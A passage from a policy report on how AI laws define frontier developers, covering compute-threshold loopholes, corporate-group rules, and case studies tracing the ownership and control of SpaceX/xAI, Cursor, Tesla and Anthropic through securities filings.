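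Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on the expert group's draft, defend compute thresholds more firmly. They accept that extra computing at the time of use makes models better, but argue that when this amount is equal, the model with more training still tends to perform better. They also argue that compute use differs so much between developers that most would know whether a law covers them. They would combine compute with tests of capability, and use exemptions and lighter tiers of duty to protect small companies.

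Whether a combined test joins its criteria with "or" or "and" affects how its scope changes over time. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares two versions of SB 1047. A May 2024 draft covered models above 10^26 operations *or* models with similar performance, so its scope could grow as training became more efficient. The final bill covered only models that exceeded both that compute threshold *and* a $100 million cost threshold, so its scope could shrink as computing became cheaper. Compute is also a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and the Institute warns that definitions with several layers of proxies can drift from their purpose. US export controls once defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. Officials raised the threshold repeatedly as ordinary computers caught up, but the measure itself eventually became obsolete,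 which left the controls ineffective for several years.

If a federal law defined a term poorly, a regulator might not be able to correct the definition later. US courts used to have to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024. The Institute cites a 2011 case in which a court let the Department of Energy treat motors of up to three horsepower as "small electric motors". Such a reading would now be harder to defend. If Congress placed duties on a "developer" without mentioning affiliates, an agency that later extended the word to sister companies would risk a lawsuit.

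A fixed compute threshold will also cover many more models over time. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She wants Congress to direct a federal AI standards body to maintain a definition of frontier AI based on capability. That would probably improve the list of covered models, but it would not settle which company in a group is responsible for each one.

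### Ways of staying under a line

The obvious way to avoid these duties is to split training between subsidiaries, as in the split-training example. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) defines a developer in a way that can include several legal entities in formal partnership. Tarn Lab and Tarn Studio would count as one developer if they had such a partnership. But two subsidiaries that follow instructions from the same parent may never sign a formal agreement, so a legislature would also need to cover companies under common control.

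A group can also further train a model it already has. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommended that the United States count further training when it uses more than 15 percent of the computing used for the original model, because the gain in performance becomes statistically significant at about 14 percent. Suppose Tarn Lab trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and Tarn Studio adds 0.12 × 10^26. The addition is about 13 percent, so it would not count, although it brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26. SB 53 avoids this gap because its definition of a model counts every material modification, but it does not resolve which company reached the threshold.

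Expanding a small trained model into a larger one also reduces the computing needed for training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the reduction at 20 to 76 percent, so a model that would need 2 × 10^26 operations from scratch might need as few as 0.48 × 10^26.

Distillation can save more computing, reducing what is needed by up to about ten times. Suppose Tarn Lab spends 0.9 × 10^26 operations on a "teacher" model that it never releases, and Tarn Studio uses the teacher's answers to train a new model with only 0.2 × 10^26. Casper and colleagues would add the teacher's training to the student's, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos would adjust for the saving, which could make the student equivalent to a model trained with 2 × 10^26. Adding works well inside a group, where someone has a record of the teacher's training. The adjustment is more useful when an unrelated company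 owns the teacher and sells access to it, because the buyer may not know how much computing was used to train the teacher.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate tier for distilled models costing at least $5 million in compute. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, legislators removed it, probably because they realised that other techniques could also produce small, powerful models. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, covers a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if the developer's models cost more than $100 million in total over the previous twelve months. That total includes the cost of the teacher, the larger model from which a smaller one is distilled. But if each company counts only its own spending, a group could avoid the rule by developing the expensive teacher in one subsidiary and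 the cheap distilled model in another.

A group could also escape the duties by publishing the first stage of a model. Casper and colleagues would not count free, openly available models, since anyone can use them, so Tarn Lab could release a half-finished model for anyone to download and Tarn Studio could continue developing it. To prevent this, they suggest counting anything the developer itself released within about six months before the new project began, but a group could still escape by waiting seven months.

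Leaving costs out of the count is less visible. Casper and colleagues want developers to include data preparation, abandoned branches of a training run and work bought from others. They criticise earlier guidance from the industry's Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission for allowing some of these exclusions. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget omits the cost of training a stronger model that DeepSeek used to teach it. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data, but the developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that others could audit.

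They also recommend separate thresholds for money and computing, because a developer can substitute one for the other. Data written by people is expensive and uses almost no computing, while machine-generated data is cheap and uses a lot. Having both thresholds also helps with corporate groups. If Tarn Data Centres generates data for Tarn Lab, Tarn Holdings can in practice set the price, so the recorded cost may mean little, but the number of operations does not depend on the price.

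Training thresholds don't count the extra computing a model uses when it is run. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount at this stage usually makes up for about 100 times less training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate this stage, notes that existing compute thresholds omit it but still finds them useful for screening. The omission matters for corporate groups because one company may train a model and another may run it. Overby Cloud could affect how capable Tarn Lab's model is in practice by deciding how much computing each answer may use.

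Even a perfect counting rule would depend on honest reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures and have had no independent technical way to check whether a developer has split a training run across reporting boundaries. Two sister companies could each accurately report a small amount of compute, and no one would add the two amounts together.

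### Which rules survive a reorganisation

Suppose Tarn Lab spends $1.2 billion of investors' money a year on general-purpose AI research and has trained a model above the compute line. Tarn Holdings could move half of the work to Tarn Studio, so that each company spends $600 million and does part of the training. Or, on 1 July, it could transfer all the researchers, weights and contracts to a new subsidiary, Tarn Models, and leave Tarn Lab as an empty company.

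| Rule | Company it names after the split | Company it names after the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on whoever trained a model above the line | Possibly none | Tarn Lab, for the existing model |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger, counting each company alone | None, from the following year | Tarn Lab, until the end of the year |
| Casper and colleagues' definition of a developer | Both, if they have a formal agreement | Tarn Lab, for the existing model |
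| A spending trigger that counts the whole group | The group | The group |

For six months after the transfer, the sample trigger would cover Tarn Lab, which no longer does anything, but not Tarn Models, which holds the weights. Tarn Lab remains covered because it spent $1.2 billion in the previous year. Tarn Models plans to spend only $600 million between July and December, so it is not covered until January, when it plans a full year's spending.

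Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss regulating "closely related groups of entities" where necessary, and point to four existing legal techniques. Courts can pierce the corporate veil, which means ignoring the separation between a company and its owners. Bankruptcy courts can pool the property and debts of related companies. Labour law sometimes treats closely integrated companies as one employer, and banking law uses common control as a test. They add that bad-faith attempts to evade the law would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

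That is reassuring about deliberate evasion, but groups also reorganise to raise money, reduce tax or prepare for a sale. US courts rarely pierce the corporate veil, and an ordinary reorganisation would give them little reason to. A court would also decide long after a safety report was due. Common control is the most useful of the four for this purpose, because a legislature can write it into the definition of a developer and a company can apply it in advance.

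The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) shows how a law could place duties on a whole group. It regulates "gatekeepers", large platform companies designated by the European Commission. The duties fall on an "undertaking", which includes all companies linked by direct or indirect control, so moving a service from one subsidiary to another does not remove them. Control means the possibility of exercising decisive influence, so the test does not depend on a fixed shareholding. Article 13, reproduced in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, forbids a company to split its services "through contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to avoid the size thresholds. The Commission can also designate a company below those thresholds, and can revise a designation at any time if the facts change substantially.

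This definition refers to control of one enterprise or undertaking by another, so it is less clear whether Tarn Lab and Tarn Studio would count as one group if Ida Lind owned them separately, with no holding company above them. The definition would also miss a joint project between Tarn Lab and an independent company such as Overby Cloud. Casper and colleagues' partnership rule would include that project, so a legislature would need both tests.

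In both of Tarn's reorganisations, the group-wide rule identifies the group but not the company that should do the work. A duty on whichever company currently holds the weights would be more precise, and would move to Tarn Models on 1 July. But Overby Cloud also has a copy, so such a rule would need to distinguish the developer's copy from a host's.

### Unrelated businesses and blurred responsibility

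Suppose a telephone company with 100,000 employees buys Tarn Lab and merges it into itself, so that the telephone company becomes the developer. If the law regulates companies as a whole, duties about staff vetting or internal controls could extend to people who repair cables. A law that regulates groups could create the same problem without a merger, as soon as the telephone company bought Tarn Lab's shares.

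Financial regulators have dealt with a similar difficulty. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, distinguish rules that constrain one activity from rules that constrain a combination of activities inside a company. Minimum capital requirements for banks are of the second kind because they relate a bank's funding to its lending. Borio and colleagues suggest that large technology companies offering payments or loans may need to form a holding company and put their financial work in designated subsidiaries. Regulators can then supervise those subsidiaries closely and leave the other businesses alone, provided they ensure that trouble at the parent does not cause the subsidiaries to fail.

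A legislature could ask AI groups to do the same by putting their researchers, weights and training contracts in one designated company. The telephone company's cable engineers would be outside that company. But a designated company has to be reasonably separate to be worth supervising, and AI groups often want their models in all their products. Borio and colleagues mention a similar concern in finance, where barriers between businesses could undermine the way large technology companies make money.

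Their classification also qualifies the analogy with banks. A billion-dollar spending threshold for AI research covers only one activity, so a rule based on it might count as activity-based under their classification, even though it applies only to large companies. This helps Ball and Ramakrishnan answer the complaint about unrelated businesses, because their trigger doesn't require duties to extend beyond AI work. It also weakens the case for regulating a whole group, unless the danger comes from a combination of its companies, as when a lab depends on a sister company's data centre to keep its weights safe.

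The Digital Markets Act also limits the burden by treating the whole group as the gatekeeper but applying the main duties only to the services the Commission lists. An AI law could likewise count a group's resources together but confine its duties to training, storing and running frontier models.

Confining the duties still leaves open who must carry them out. A group is not a legal entity, so a regulator has to choose a company within it. If it chooses all of them, each board may assume that another is handling the duties. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and require every consequential decision to have an identifiable person as its owner, rather than a committee or a job title.

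A legislature could combine these ideas by counting spending and computing across the group, placing the duty on one designated company, and making the parent liable if that company fails. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board as one possible requirement. Because Tarn Holdings can replace Tarn Lab's directors, it could overrule a risk officer who reported only to them. The officer would also need the right to raise objections with Tarn Holdings' board, and the record would have to show who at Tarn Holdings rejected them.

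## Evidence from registers and securities filings: SpaceX and xAI

A rule that counts a whole group, or places a duty on one company in it, works only if someone can identify the group's companies. Much of the evidence is public. Company registers cover almost every legal entity, and companies that sell shares to the public must also file long disclosures, which in the United States go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

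SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models, in February 2026. xAI had taken over the social network X, formerly Twitter, a year earlier. The group is good to practise on because SpaceX had to publish ownership tables, loan terms and contracts covering all three businesses when it listed its shares in June 2026.

### Tracing a company step by step

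The search starts with a company's legal name, which usually appears in terms of service, leases, loan agreements and building permits. A product page may give only a brand. The next step is to check the register of the state or country under whose law the company exists. Companies also register in other places where they do business, so one company can have many entries.

State register entries are short and easy to misread. The Kentucky Secretary of State's *Annual Report* (2024) for SpaceX lists its state of origin as Texas, its formation date as 8 September 2020 and its principal office as Hawthorne, California. The California Secretary of State's record lists the principal office as Brownsville, Texas. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, the version of its prospectus filed on 3 June 2026, SpaceX began as a Delaware company in 2002 and became a Texas one in February 2024. The 2020 date is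 therefore probably the day it registered in Kentucky. The Kentucky report also names SpaceX's registered agent, a firm that accepts legal papers on its behalf. That firm works for many businesses, so two companies that share its address may be otherwise unconnected. Neither form requires a company to name its shareholders.

To trace a subsidiary to its parent, an investigator needs a document that names both. Loan agreements often do, because lenders want guarantees from other companies in the group. Court filings often do too, because a company in a federal lawsuit has to disclose its parent and any listed company that owns 10 percent or more of its shares. If the ultimate parent has listed shares, its securities filings will supply most of what the registers leave out, but each part of those filings has limits.

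| Document | What it has to contain | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in a US state register | Legal name, state of formation, registered agent, usually some officers | Shareholders and parent company |
| Ownership table in a prospectus | Directors, top executives and anyone with more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares | Smaller holders, whatever their other ties to the company |
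| List of subsidiaries | Each subsidiary's name, place of formation and trading names | Minor subsidiaries, which subsidiary owns which, and what each one does |
| Related-party section | Deals above $120,000 in which a director, executive, 5 percent owner or close relative has a material interest | Deals inside the group and deals with outsiders |
| Merger agreement | The parties, the steps and the surviving company | Some schedules and attachments |

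A company may leave subsidiaries off its list of subsidiaries if all the unnamed ones together would not count as a "significant" subsidiary, which roughly means one with more than a tenth of the group's assets or income. In a group with $90 billion of assets, the unnamed companies could own almost $9 billion of equipment. The list can also be hard to find. SpaceX attached its list to an earlier version of the prospectus, and the 3 June version contains only a note that the list is already on file.

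The ownership table can omit investors who matter for other reasons. The prospectus describes an investors' rights agreement to which Google is a party, but the table does not list Google, so a reader can't tell how large its stake is.

The related-party section of SpaceX's prospectus goes back to January 2023, but it leaves out transactions between companies in the same group, which can include deals made before a merger brought them together. SpaceX's accounts treat xAI and X as if they had belonged to it from 2023 through 2025, so they cancel out whatever the three businesses bought from one another in that period. Neither the section nor the accounts show how much xAI paid SpaceX before the merger.

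Every link in the chart also needs a date. A merger agreement shows only what the parties planned, and a later document is needed to show that they completed the merger. Prospectuses change between versions too. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, leaves Musk's share of the votes blank, and the version filed two days later gives the figure.

Shareholder lawsuits often make internal documents public, but they may yield less evidence about SpaceX because the bylaws it drew up for its listing send some shareholder disputes to private arbitration. If one side then goes to court over the arbitrators' decision, both sides must file their papers under seal as far as the law allows.

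### Which companies survived the mergers

X.AI Corp., the original lab, began operations in March 2023. On 28 March 2025 a holding company, X.AI Holdings Corp., acquired both X.AI Corp. and X Holdings Corp., the parent of the social network X. SpaceX acquired that holding company on 2 February 2026. In the prospectus, "xAI" means the holding company, including X, although most people use the name to mean the lab.

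SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) sets out the February merger in two steps. First, a new SpaceX subsidiary merged into X.AI Holdings Corp., making it a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX. Immediately afterwards, X.AI Holdings Corp. merged into another new subsidiary, a Nevada limited liability company that took the name X.AI Holdings LLC. The parties intended the two mergers together to count as a reorganisation for tax purposes.

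If the parties followed the merger agreement, X.AI Holdings Corp. no longer exists, although the prospectus still describes it as a wholly owned subsidiary. A regulator that addressed a notice to it would have the wrong company, but this would probably do little harm, because the survivor of a merger normally takes over the other company's property and debts.

The group's borrowing is the best guide to its lower-level subsidiaries. In June 2025 X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC borrowed $2 billion, and five subsidiaries of X.AI Corp. guaranteed the loans: AIQ Phase LLC, CTC Holding LLC, CTC Property LLC, LLZ Build LLC and MZX Tech LLC. Searching a register for "xAI" or "Grok" would not turn up any of these five. Lenders usually ask for guarantees from the companies that hold valuable assets, so a list of guarantors is a good place to look for the owners of data centres.

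| Company | Position | What the filings connect it with |
|---|---|---|
| Space Exploration Technologies Corp. | Listed parent, formed under Texas law | The whole group |
| X.AI Holdings LLC | Wholly owned by the parent | Holding company for the lab and the social network |
| X.AI Corp. | Below X.AI Holdings | The lab's operations since 2023; loans and guarantees |
| X.AI LLC | Indirect subsidiary of the parent | Loans, and $3 billion of notes sold to investors |
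| CTC Property LLC | Subsidiary of X.AI Corp. | A data-centre campus and leased computing equipment |
| MZX Tech LLC | Subsidiary of X.AI Corp. | Power generation for a data centre |
| X Corp. | Indirect subsidiary of the parent | The social network's loans |

### The data centres and the trainer of Grok

SpaceX's main AI data centres are in Memphis, Tennessee, and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. CTC and MZX are the most likely owners. In April 2025 CTC set up a joint venture, Stateline Power, with a subsidiary of the energy company Solaris to supply electricity to what the prospectus calls CTC's "data center campus". MZX later took over CTC's share of the venture and the contract to rent its generators.

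The notes on the loans and the joint venture do not give an address for either company. To tie each company to a site, an investigator would need county land records and the air-pollution permits for the gas turbines. Even then, the company that owns the land may not own the machines on it.

SpaceX depends on Stateline for power but does not control it. CTC put in $86 million for 49.9 percent, and Solaris's subsidiary contributed equipment and expenses worth the same amount for 50.1 percent. SpaceX does not count Stateline as a subsidiary, because a Solaris company runs the generators and SpaceX cannot decide what happens to them after the first rental term. SpaceX also lacks control under the FTC's half-the-votes test.

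It is harder to tell which company trains Grok. The accounts describe the models as SpaceX's, and define "SpaceX" as the parent company and all its wholly owned subsidiaries. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC are the most likely trainers, because X.AI Corp. has been the lab's company from the start and both companies signed its loan agreements. Ownership of the computers is weak evidence of who trains the models, because SpaceX also rents capacity to Anthropic.

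The company that trains the models may also have changed during 2026. Musk announced in May that xAI would no longer be a separate company under SpaceX, and on 6 July xAI took the name SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). An application to the US trademark office for the name SPACEXAI, dated 6 May, was still waiting for an examiner on 1 August (USPTO, 2026). SpaceX also renamed its AI division "Super Intelligence" in its third-quarter results, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026).

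None of these announcements changes a company's legal name, because that requires a filing with the state that registered the company. But if SpaceX has moved its AI researchers into the parent company, as Musk's statement suggests, the listed parent itself may have trained the newer versions of Grok.

In December 2023, the European Commission opened a case under its law on online platforms against X and its Irish subsidiary, Twitter International Unlimited Company, which was later renamed X Internet Unlimited Company. Two years later, it imposed a €120 million fine on the Irish company, X, xAI and Musk personally, which reduced the risk of naming the wrong company. All four have challenged the decision in court.

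### Musk's votes

SpaceX's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. According to SpaceX, Musk's 11.3 percent of Class A and 93.6 percent of Class B would give him 84.4 percent of all votes after the listing. Class B shareholders elect 51 percent of the board. Removing Musk as a director, chief executive or chairman also requires a majority of the Class B votes, so in practice no one can remove him without his consent. SpaceX may issue more Class B shares only to him, his family and certain entities that its charter permits.

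Elon Musk's share of the votes is much larger than his financial stake. It includes 1.3 billion restricted shares that he can vote now but will keep only if SpaceX meets a series of targets. All of these shares depend on SpaceX's market value. Most also require a colony of at least one million people on Mars, and the rest require data centres away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. The restricted shares carry about 19 percent of all votes. If he lost them, he would still have about 81 percent of the remaining votes.

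Class A and Class B shares receive the same dividends, so Musk's financial stake depends on how many shares he holds, not on their votes. SpaceX's *Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives the final number of shares sold as 638.9 million. On that basis, Musk holds about 46 percent of all shares, including the restricted ones. Most of his shares are in the names of trusts, with Musk as trustee, so a list of registered shareholders would make one holder look like several.

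Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* (2026), citing Fortune, reports that Musk had about 82 percent of the votes by October. SpaceX had by then issued new Class A shares to buy another company. The SEC's method counts 350 million Class B shares that Musk could buy by exercising options, and leaving them out would give a lower figure. Either figure is far above half, so Musk controls SpaceX under every test in use.

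### Twenty billion dollars of leases

SpaceX's largest deals with an insider are leases of computing equipment. Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX board member, founded and runs the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, which leases the equipment to an xAI subsidiary under three agreements. Payments under the agreements total $6,986 million, $6,633 million and $6,587 million, or $20.2 billion combined. The parent company or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. The group paid $885 million under these leases in 2025 and $1,917 million in the first four months of 2026.

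The related-party section does not name the subsidiary, but the accounts show that it is CTC. A note on recent events records that CTC signed a five-year lease with Valor on 24 April 2026 for $6,587 million, the same amount as the third agreement. The related-party section describes a single subsidiary as the tenant in all three agreements, so CTC must have signed the other two as well.

The owner of the equipment is harder to identify. The section uses "Valor" to mean the firm and all its affiliates, and the ownership table lists thirty Valor entities that hold SpaceX shares. The chips might belong to any of these entities or to a company that holds no SpaceX shares.

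At least some of these deals began as sales. In a sale and leaseback, a company sells equipment for cash and then rents it back from the buyer. US accounting rules recognise the sale only if the buyer gains control of the equipment. If the lease lasts for most of the equipment's useful life, or the rent adds up to nearly all of its value, the seller has kept most of the benefits and risks of ownership. Accountants call this a failed sale-leaseback. The seller keeps the equipment on its balance sheet, records the cash as a loan and treats the rent as repayments.

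CTC did a deal of this kind in November 2025, and SpaceX recorded a debt of $4,507 million as a result. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* reports that the leases that failed the accounting test were among the Valor leases.

The word "failed" is misleading, because the accounting treatment does not cancel the sale. Valor presumably has legal title to equipment that appears on SpaceX's balance sheet. An investigator would identify CTC as the owner of the machines from the accounts, but Valor from the contract. The contract matters more if CTC stops paying and Valor tries to recover the chips.

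The leases do not give Valor control, though they make CTC dependent on Valor's equipment and Valor dependent on one tenant for a very large sum. Gracias's funds have a 4 percent economic stake in SpaceX, the second-largest disclosed after Musk's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026). But they hold only Class A shares, which carry less than 1 percent of the votes, and Gracias has one of eight seats on a board that Musk dominates through his shares. Valor could still have some power under the looser securities test if the leases let it decide how CTC uses the equipment.

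The size of a deal is a poor guide to control. In 2025 xAI paid about $2 million in rent to Musk Industries LLC, which is tiny compared with the Valor leases. Musk owns Musk Industries, so it is under common control with SpaceX.

### Tesla's batteries and Tesla's shares

Musk is also chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, and owned about 20 percent of it in November 2025. xAI bought goods and services worth $191 million from Tesla in 2024, $506 million in 2025 and $303 million in the first four months of 2026. The 2026 total includes $269 million for Megapacks, Tesla's large batteries, in April alone. SpaceX's other businesses bought another $147 million from Tesla in 2025. xAI's revenue from Tesla that year was only $2 million.

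The trade has continued since the listing. Asianet Newsable's *TSLA, SPCX Boards Confirm Special Committees On Potential Combination* (2026) compares the two companies' third-quarter reports. SpaceX recorded $151 million of Megapack purchases, while Tesla recorded $221 million of revenue from selling them to SpaceX, presumably because the two companies record the same batteries at different times. Tesla also had $648 million of deferred revenue for Megapacks it had not fully delivered. An investigator with only one company's accounts could therefore substantially misjudge the size of the trade in any one quarter.

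Tesla also owns SpaceX shares, and published accounts differ on how it got them. Asianet Newsable reports that Tesla invested about $2 billion in SpaceX stock in March, while Engadget reports that Tesla invested in xAI and that this investment became SpaceX stock. SpaceX's prospectus supports Engadget's account, listing 19.0 million shares for Tesla as part of the price of xAI. According to the prospectus, SpaceX issued the shares after a regulatory review ended on 12 March, which explains why Asianet Newsable reported a March investment in SpaceX.

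The merger price is also consistent with this. Each xAI share was worth 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, or $75.46 for staff who preferred cash. Dividing $75.46 by 0.1433 values a SpaceX share at $526.59, or $105.32 after the five-for-one split in May. At that price, Tesla's 18,990,195 shares were worth $2.0 billion. The holding is less than 1 percent of SpaceX's Class A shares, so it gives Tesla no control.

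### How Cursor moved from partner to subsidiary

On 19 April 2026 SpaceX made two agreements with Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor. The first was for joint work on improving Grok and possibly on new models. The second gave SpaceX an option to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares and bound Anysphere to some exclusivity. If SpaceX gave up the option, it would owe a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) described the deal at the time as a right to buy the company for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the work.

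According to the prospectus, SpaceX could exercise the option during a thirty-day window opening seven trading days after its listing was complete, or on 30 September if that came first. The share sale closed on 15 June. SpaceX announced on 16 June that it was exercising the option, according to *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), a statement from Anysphere's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. That was before the window should have opened, so the companies had presumably agreed to act sooner.

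They signed a merger agreement the same day. According to Open Magazine's *SpaceX to Acquire Cursor Maker Anysphere in $60 Billion AI Bet* (2026), the other party was X67 Inc., a SpaceX subsidiary, and Anysphere would survive as a wholly owned subsidiary. The acquisition took effect on 14 August, as The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reports, and Cursor was still buying companies the day before. A list of SpaceX's subsidiaries from June would therefore miss Anysphere and any company it had bought.

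Before 14 August, the agreements made Anysphere dependent on SpaceX but did not give SpaceX a vote on Anysphere's board. SpaceX may already have been a beneficial owner of Anysphere's shares under the sixty-day rule in securities law. SpaceX has had complete control of Anysphere since 14 August.

SpaceX and Cursor began their joint work on Grok while they were still independent companies. Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* reports that they collaborated on Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, and that Cursor used SpaceX's computing resources to develop models. If each company carried out part of the training, these models could be a real example of the split-training problem. An investigator would need to know how much computing each company used and who directed the work. The August purchase made the two companies affiliates, but it does not show who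 trained a model before then.

### Applying the California and New York tests

SpaceX's accounts combine SpaceX, xAI and X because Musk held a majority of the votes in each. An accountant's finding of common control does not bind a court, but the facts behind it are useful evidence. Musk's voting majorities satisfy both the mechanical test for control in merger law and the looser test in securities law, so the companies are affiliates under any plausible reading of SB 53.

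xAI and SpaceX were already affiliates when SB 53 came into force in January 2026, before their February merger, because Musk controlled both. SpaceX's space and satellite businesses had revenue of $15.5 billion in 2025, well above the $500 million threshold, so whichever company trained Grok was already a large frontier developer, and the merger did not change that. The only doubt is whether "person", which SB 53 does not define, includes an individual such as Musk, as one would expect. If it does, any new lab in which he held most of the votes would be a large frontier developer as soon as it began to train a frontier model.

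Tesla is a closer case. Musk owns about a fifth of the company, well below half, so Tesla is not an affiliate under the mechanical test. Under the securities test, his position as chief executive and director counts in favour of control, and the overlap between the two companies' boards does too, to a lesser degree. Engadget notes that Ira Ehrenpreis, who chairs two of Tesla's board committees, joined SpaceX's board in February, and that both companies still call him independent. SpaceX's prospectus describes its dealings with Tesla under a heading about Musk and his "affiliated entities".

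The evidence against Musk controlling Tesla is stronger. SpaceX's accounts do not combine Tesla with the companies under Musk's common control. The boards of Tesla and SpaceX have been discussing a merger since the autumn, which would need the votes of half of Tesla's outstanding shares, far more than Musk has. *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026) quotes Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, telling shareholders on 3 December that the talks had not yet produced an agreement. A chief executive who has to negotiate for a company through independent committees does not fully control it, but a court that read the words "or otherwise" broadly could still disagree.

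Whether Tesla counts as part of the group hardly matters for the revenue threshold, which SpaceX exceeds many times over without Tesla. It might matter if xAI let Tesla's engineers use an unreleased model. Even a court that would not treat a wholly owned sister company as a third party might treat Tesla as one, because Tesla has mostly different shareholders. xAI would then have to publish a transparency report.

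The ownership information New York receives depends on which company files the disclosure statement. If SpaceX's parent company now trains Grok, the developer is a listed company, and the statement must name only current owners of 50 percent or more. If X.AI Corp. or X.AI LLC trains it, the developer is a private company with a listed parent, and the state's two disclosure rules overlap. The information also depends on whether the state determines ownership by multiplying shareholdings down the chain or by looking at voting power.

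| Developer | 50 percent list if the state multiplies stakes | 50 percent list if it looks for voting power |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's parent company | Nobody | Musk |
| X.AI Corp. or X.AI LLC | SpaceX and any holding companies in between | The same companies, and Musk |

Musk owns about 46 percent of the shares, so multiplying stakes would leave him off the list in either case. If the parent company were the developer, its ownership list would be empty, even though Musk can outvote all other shareholders combined.

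On the literal reading, a private developer would also have to file the list of 5 percent owners. The list covers the past five years, so it would have to include investors who held 5 percent of xAI before the merger, even if their share of the much larger merged company is now too small to appear in SpaceX's ownership table. If SpaceX claimed the lighter rule for listed groups, the state could answer that the ultimate parent under the FTC's rules is Musk, who has no listed shares. However, the RAISE Act does not adopt those rules.

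The filing might at least show which company trains Grok. If SpaceX follows the law, New York's published list of developers in 2027 should include the parent company or a subsidiary. If Tesla and SpaceX merge after that, the group will probably have to file a new statement, because the merger would change its owners.

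## Evidence from voting rights and competition inquiries: Anthropic and OpenAI

An ownership table is enough to identify who controls SpaceX, because Musk has both the largest stake and most of the votes, but it would be misleading for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The body that chooses most of Anthropic's directors has no financial stake in the company, and the body that chooses OpenAI's directors owned about a quarter of the shares when it gained its present powers. The largest outside investors in both companies cannot elect any directors.

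### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic, PBC is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. It applied to list its shares on 26 October 2026, amended the application in November and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock:

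| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of ordinary votes in total | Yes |
| F | The Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of ordinary votes, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors, from a single share | No |
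| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

"Ordinary votes" here means votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of any director the trust does not choose. The Class F share always carries 50.1 percent of them, no matter how many Class A shares Anthropic issues.

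The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority vote of the seven co-founders directs the whole of that share, so any four can outvote the other three and every public shareholder. If no majority agrees, the share follows the split among the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI* adds that the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow down anyone trying to replace it.

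The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its Class T share has no expiry date and lets it elect four of the company's seven directors. In October the trust had one vacancy and four trustees: the health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs it; Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

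Anthropic added the founders' extra votes only for the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blogger's summary from 7 October, describes a board on which ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and president, holders of preferred shares elected one director, and the trust could elect four. One of the trust's seats was then vacant, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust's right to elect most of the board therefore did not give it a working majority while that seat was empty.

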